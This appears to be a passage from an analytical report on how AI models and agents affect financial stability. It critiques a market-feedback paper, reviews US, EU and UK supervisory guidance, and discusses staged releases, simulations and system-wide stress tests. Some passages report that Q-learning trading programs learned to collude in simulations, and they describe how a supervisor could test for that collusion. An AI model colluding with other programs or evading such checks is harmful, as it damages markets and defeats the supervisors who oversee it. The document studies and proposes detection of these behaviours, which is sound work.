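A more basic problem is that the paper contradicts itself about how AI affects market depth. It calls λ "market depth" in some places and the inverse of market depth in others. In its pricing equation, the change in price is λ times the size of orders, so λ must be price impact, which is low in a deep market. In the paper's formula, λ falls as AI adoption rises, because market makers can partly predict the shared errors. The equations therefore imply that AI makes the market deeper, but the text claims that AI erodes the depth that would otherwise restrain the feedback.

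This affects the paper's main conclusion, that risk grows faster than adoption. When a given sale moves the price less, it should also do less damage to real value, so the loop should strengthen, not weaken, as price impact rises. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the shared error varies as much as the asset's value. If the share of AI investors doubles from 35% to 70%, dividing by λ makes r about 2.12 times as large, while multiplying by λ makes it only about 1.88 times as large. The risk from the loop would then grow more slowly than the paper claims.

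Informed traders may place larger orders when each unit traded moves the price less, which would be a reason to divide by λ. But an order's effect on the price is its size times λ, so the larger orders and the smaller λ would largely cancel out. The value of r also depends on the unit in which orders are counted, because λ is a price change per unit traded while φ, ρ and β are pure numbers. Counting in hundreds of shares instead of single shares would make λ 100 times as large. The 18–54% range is therefore best treated as an illustration. Even if the formula is wrong, shared errors don't cancel out, and feedback can enlarge their effects.

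### Whether varied models would steady the market

Meng and Chen accept that AI can improve prices and reduce costs when adoption is moderate, models differ and feedback is weak. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, similarly argues that the risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are and how closely their actions are linked. Gong's argument is mainly conceptual, but the FRAIL results suggest how variety could help. If seven of the 15 depositors always left their money in, as DeepSeek's agents might, the other eight could withdraw only about 8 units and the bank would remain solvent.

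That calculation may be too optimistic. DeepSeek's agents kept a bank safe when all the other depositors were DeepSeek agents, but they might have withdrawn their money if they had seen others do so. They also failed in all five debt-rollover simulations, so a model that steadies one market may not steady another. Using different models also doesn't guarantee different decisions. The quantitative funds of 2007 were separate firms, but their portfolios were similar enough for one fund's sales to hurt the others.

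Variety among investors makes the worst outcome less likely, but it can also prevent the best one when they would all gain most from making the same choice. In the ECB's fund with θ at 0.6, everybody would get 1.20 if they all stayed. If half of the 30 active investors redeem because they reason differently, they get 1.00 and those who stay get about 1.07. That is still more than the 0.79 a lone investor would get by staying when everyone else redeems.

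Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe "optimal herding", in which investors make good use of the information in others' trades by following them. They argue that this improves market discipline but warn that it could still affect financial stability. For instance, if many well-informed investors leave a badly run fund, the others are right to follow. But they would also follow if the first investors had left because of a shared mistake. Hansen and Lee also found that their AI agents had inherited some human biases, so replacing people with AI would not necessarily remove the human causes of herding.

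There is much less evidence from real markets than from simulations. In August 2007, similar strategies failed together, but they used conventional quantitative models. Meng and Chen cite a 12.4% one-day fall in Japan's Nikkei share index in August 2024 as an example of correlated algorithmic trading, but the size of the fall alone does not show that AI caused it. Gong studied how share prices responded to announcements about AI agents, but those responses reflect what investors expected of the technology, not how AI investors trade.

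Meng and Chen's comparison of institutions' returns is more relevant. If AI investors make the same mistakes in good times and bad, their returns should vary about as much from one investor to another in a crisis as in a calm market. Among institutions that disclosed using AI, the spread of returns was 1.08 times as large in turbulent quarters as in calm ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among other institutions, it was 1.41 times as large. This fits their theory, but the returns are quarterly estimates based on reported holdings, and the sample contains few crises. Institutions that use AI may also differ from the rest in size or investments, which could produce the same pattern.

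Daily trading records would allow a sharper test. So would an event that suddenly cut some investors off from a widely used model, because any change in how similarly those investors traded would be easier to attribute to the model. Italy's ban on ChatGPT was such an event. According to Meng and Chen, Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study how much people in finance had come to depend on AI, but not whether they traded as a herd.

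## What supervisors require and which tests reveal these failures

Most rules on financial models require each firm to check its own models. These checks can catch a model that has become inaccurate, but they are less likely to catch one that seems accurate when tested alone but does harm once customers, criminals or other firms' programs respond to it.

### Model-risk guidance for American banks

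From April 2011, American bank supervisors relied on SR 11-7, their guidance on managing model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets out principles instead of enforceable rules. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

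The guidance comes closest to measuring deployed error in its section on outcomes analysis, which "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". Such a comparison could have exposed the failure of the subprime mortgage models. By the end of 2003, before lenders made the worst loans, an analyst could have seen that loans from 2001 had defaulted more often than forecast. But the comparison would not have shown that lenders were screening applicants less carefully.

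A bank needs to know why a model is performing badly to choose a remedy. The agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model, which suits a change in the economy better than a change that the model itself caused. They ask banks to watch for changes in products, clients, market conditions and several other things, but don't list the effects of the model's own decisions. The sections on validation mention limited data only in general terms and don't discuss refused applicants, whose outcomes a lender can't observe unless it approves some of them at random.

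Banks should also assess the combined risk from their models, including "interactions and dependencies among models" and reliance on the same data. By assessing this, a bank could find that its credit score and fraud filter depend on the same faulty record, but it would not learn that its competitors rely on that record too.

The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. They leave each bank to decide how to control them. The guidance also doesn't count fixed rules as models if they have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the rule behind the selling program of May 2010 might fall outside the guidance even if a bank used it.

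In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change to national banks and withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The OCC and the other agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act deals with feedback more directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

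Article 15 could apply to the invented lender that refused all newcomers after a few unlucky defaults. But the lender could argue that its model doesn't "continue to learn" because staff refit it once a year and release the result as a new version, even though the feedback would be the same.

Gaming also fits the article poorly, because it changes the data even if none of the model's earlier outputs were biased. The article doesn't set a test that would measure gaming.

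The high-risk credit category also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that recorded every blocked account application as fraud would create the kind of loop that Article 15 describes, but its fraud filter would not be high-risk under the credit category. AI trading isn't currently a high-risk use either, although the list is reviewed every year, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

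The credit-scoring duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Trading algorithms that change a little at a time

Under the financial markets law MiFID II and its technical standards, European trading firms must already test an algorithm before using it and after any material change. ESMA (2026) described its February briefing as a "nonbinding convergence tool" to help national supervisors apply these rules consistently.

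ESMA says a firm should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations "could accumulate over time" into a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its program only when an update changes the average order size by more than 5%. If each weekly update increases it by 2%, no single update triggers a test, but the average order is 2.8 times as large after a year.

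The required stress test mostly checks capacity. A firm's systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades from the previous six months. This could reveal a system that fails under heavy load, but it would not have revealed the danger on 6 May 2010, when the selling program worked as designed.

Limits on orders would have been more useful that day. Firms must block orders that exceed set prices, sizes or message rates, and traders must not be able to override these blocks on their own. ESMA also expects firms to limit the size of the whole order as well as the smaller orders a program splits it into. A limit of 20,000 contracts on the whole order would have stopped the 75,000-contract sale, but ESMA lets firms choose their own limits, and this firm might have set a higher one.

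A price limit might not have helped. If the limit moves with the latest market price, a program can sell a little below that price, push the market down, and sell again a little lower, with every order passing the check.

None of these controls would reveal the kind of collusion that Q-learning programs developed in simulations, because their orders were unusually small.

### What one firm cannot see

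In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole British financial system, considered what might happen if many AI agents responded to similar information. It published its views in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that widespread use of agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent worked as intended.

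The committee also wants to ensure that increasingly autonomous models behave as intended, and calls for clear liability for fraud or error, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*. A firm can test its own agent's behaviour, but it can't test what will happen when its agent and those of 50 other firms all try to move money on the same morning.

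The committee considers current use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. Business Quarter also gives figures from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions made by people and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. While 22% of firms had agents with conditional autonomy, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control.

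The Bank also warned against relying on a single provider of critical software, after failures in cloud services from Microsoft and Google. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* describes this as a general concern about financial firms, but the same problem can arise when firms build their agents on one AI model.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse this shared exposure mathematically. They begin with one agent and calculate its expected harm in much the same way as a bank calculates expected loss on a loan:

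expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × how far the harm can spread

They then consider many agents that use the same underlying model. As with the shared errors of AI investors, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in that model.

A hypothetical example shows why a test at one firm would miss this. In one market, each of 100 firms' agents fails independently in 2.5% of months. In another, each agent fails independently in 2% of months, and a fault in the shared model makes all of them fail in a further 0.5%. Each firm's failure rate is about 2.5% in either market. But the chance that half the agents fail in the same month is practically zero in the first market, while in the second all of them fail together about once every 17 years on average, and would do so even if there were 1,000 firms.

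Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can develop a common risk without a shared fault. If they copy one another more when conditions worsen, their actions become linked. Using several underlying models would therefore help with shared faults but might not solve the problem of copying.

The paper mainly recommends limiting dependence on any single model in advance, because it finds that monitoring can't remove the shared risk. That finding follows partly from the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action. If a bank could hold large payments for an hour before making them final, monitoring would be more useful than the theory implies. The paper is preliminary, its numerical parameters are illustrative, and its authors, who work in the Federal Reserve System, give only their own views.

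### Scoring a forecast by its effect on the market

Financial researchers usually rank forecasting models by their errors on past data. In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) proposes that they also report how a model's accuracy changes when people trade on its forecasts. He proves that past data alone can't show this if nobody was trading on the forecasts when the data were collected.

His example has a signal H with mean 0 and variance 1. If nobody trades on it, the return on an asset equals H plus noise with variance 0.25. A bold model forecasts H, and a cautious one forecasts 0.25H. When traders act on a forecast, they push the return in the opposite direction to the one forecast. For example, buying an asset before it rises raises its price and leaves less of the rise to come.

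Let c be the weight a model puts on the signal (1 or 0.25) and α the intensity with which traders adopt its forecasts. With Schmitt's chosen strength of feedback, the mean squared error is

(c × (1 + 1.35α) − 1)² + 0.25

| Adoption (α) | Error of bold model | Error of cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (past data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The bold model is far better on past data but far worse when adoption is complete. If 1.35 were replaced by zero, the first row would be the same, but the bold model would remain better at every level of adoption. An analyst could not use the old records to distinguish between these two markets.

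Retraining wouldn't solve the problem. After traders fully adopt the bold model, the weight that best fits the new data is −0.35. If they adopt the retrained model, the best weight becomes 1.47, then −0.99 after another round, and the swings keep widening. A firm that knew the strength of the feedback could choose a weight of about 0.43 and bring the error back down to 0.25.

A firm can estimate the feedback by varying its trades at random and measuring how prices respond. Schmitt shows how this estimate becomes more accurate as the number of trades grows, assuming price impact is proportional to trade size. In real markets, impact tends to grow with the square root of trade size, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. A firm that scaled up results from small test orders in proportion to size would therefore overestimate the impact of large ones. Random trades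 also cost money, and a test in a calm market may be a poor guide to a day when most buyers have left.

Models whose actions have little effect on outcomes don't need this extra testing. Schmitt proves that the gap between historical and deployed error is small for such models, however complex they are. A simple program can have a large gap if it controls enough money. The American guidance suggests measuring a model's importance by, for example, the size of the portfolio it affects. For price impact, a more useful measure would be the size of the model's trades relative to the orders waiting in the market.

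Schmitt also recommends tests against opponents that adapt and against groups of similar models. His figures illustrate the theory and don't come from a real market, so they can't show how often the ranking of real forecasting models would reverse.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release measures how people actually respond to a new model. The firm uses the new model for a random group of customers and keeps the old one for everyone else. Changes in the economy affect both groups, so a difference between them should come from the model. This reasoning fails if the new model also affects the customers still on the old one.

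Suppose a lender's old credit score has a 5% default rate. A new score also uses card balances but gives more weight to low ones, and on past data it would reduce the rate to 4%. The lender uses the new score for a random half of applicants in some towns. Applicants hear that paying down a card for a week helps, and they do so without knowing which score they will get.

The share of applicants who fake a low balance grows with the share who face the new score. It is 20% when half of applicants face the new score and 40% when all of them do. Suppose each 10 percentage points of faking adds 0.75 percentage points to the default rate under the new score and 0.5 under the old one.

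| Towns | Default rate, new score | Default rate, old score | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score only | – | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Each score for half of applicants | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.75% |
| New score only | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |

Switching everyone to the new score raises defaults by 2 percentage points. But if the lender looked only at the towns with both scores, it would conclude that the new score reduces defaults by half a point. The spillover hides the increase because the new score has also made the old one worse.

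Collecting more loans in the mixed towns would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. With 20 of these towns and 2,000 loans in each, the apparent half-point improvement would be about twice its standard error, enough for many analysts to accept it as real.

To find the true effect, the lender needs some towns where nobody gets the new score and others where everybody does. This needs a larger test, because default rates also differ between towns for local reasons. If those differences are typically 1.5 percentage points and the lender uses 20 towns of each kind, the 2-point difference between towns with only the new score and those with only the old score would be about four times its standard error. But the 0.75-point difference between the mixed towns and those with only the old score would be just 1.5 times its standard error, too small to distinguish reliably from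 chance. The test would also cause about 1,100 extra defaults, 800 of them in the towns with only the new score.

Tips about credit scores can spread online from one town to another, and the untouched towns would then no longer be a clean comparison. The lender would also have to wait a year or more to see which loans default, and applicants might keep learning after the test ended.

Spillovers can make a fraud control look better than it is. Suppose a bank loses £100 per customer to fraud, then applies a new filter to half its customers. Criminals move to the other half, so losses fall to £60 per customer in the filtered group and rise to £140 in the other. Comparing the two groups suggests that the filter saves £80 per customer, but the bank's total losses haven't changed.

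### Simulations in which others respond

Traders in one market all face the same prices, so a firm testing a new trading program may have no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulated market by running it with and without the program. They can also see what happens when many copies of the program trade at once, without risking real money.

A simulation that only replays old prices, like the one used to test language-model traders with false news, can't show how trading programs affect one another. Schmitt points to existing market simulators that can. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are also using simulated markets to study AI agents that manage portfolios, in a joint project called Project Logos.

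A supervisor could use such a market to look for collusion. Once several programs had settled into a pattern, the supervisor could replace one with a program that always trades the competitive amount. If the others began to trade more heavily after each large price change and then held back again, their reaction would punish competition. The supervisor could also test for over-pruning, in which a program learns to avoid good orders after bad luck, by making the program try the abandoned orders many times and comparing their average profit with the program's estimate. Firms would have to let the supervisor run their programs.

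A simulation's main weakness is that its builders have to assume how the other participants will respond. In the Nairobi experiment, the researchers' model of gaming ranked the two published rules correctly but greatly overstated the standard rule's error. A simulation may therefore be more useful for choosing between models than for predicting losses. A firm can check its simulation by first running it on an older model whose real-world results it already knows.

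Including real AI agents in a test removes some of the guesswork, but their behaviour can depend on how their instructions are worded, as it did in the European Central Bank's simulated fund. A supervisor would need to repeat the test with the instructions and models that firms use, and again after major updates.

### Stress tests across firms

In an ordinary stress test, each firm works out whether it could survive a shock. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £1 billion by selling the same bonds, and buyers will take £4 billion of them in a day without a large fall in price. Each fund can truthfully report that its plan would work if it sold alone, but together they would try to sell £10 billion.

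The Bank of England's first system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, used a method that can reveal these failures. About 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, explained how they would act in a sudden market shock. The Bank combined their answers, examined the effects on markets, and went back to the firms for a second round. Some funds had expected to borrow more from banks in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend, which neither side could have discovered by testing only itself.

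The method would need some changes to work for AI agents. A fund manager can describe a plan, but may not know what a learning program would do in conditions it has never encountered. The firm would therefore have to run the program through the scenario, send its trades to the supervisor, and run it again with the prices that everyone's trades produced. More rounds might be needed, since the programs could respond to each new set of prices. Firms would also have to say which underlying models and data suppliers they use, so that the supervisor could test a failure that affects many firms at once.

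Such an exercise is expensive and slow, and its results can go out of date when firms retrain their programs. The results also depend on the shock chosen. For example, a scenario about falling bond prices wouldn't reveal a weakness to false news.

If the test finds a problem, the supervisor could limit each of the ten funds to selling £400 million a day. This would keep their combined sales to £4 billion a day, but it would also hold back a fund that needed to sell £1 billion when no other fund was selling. A limit on total sales would avoid this, but someone would have to track every fund's orders as they arrived and decide whose to delay. Funds that expected the total limit to apply soon might also hurry to sell before it did.
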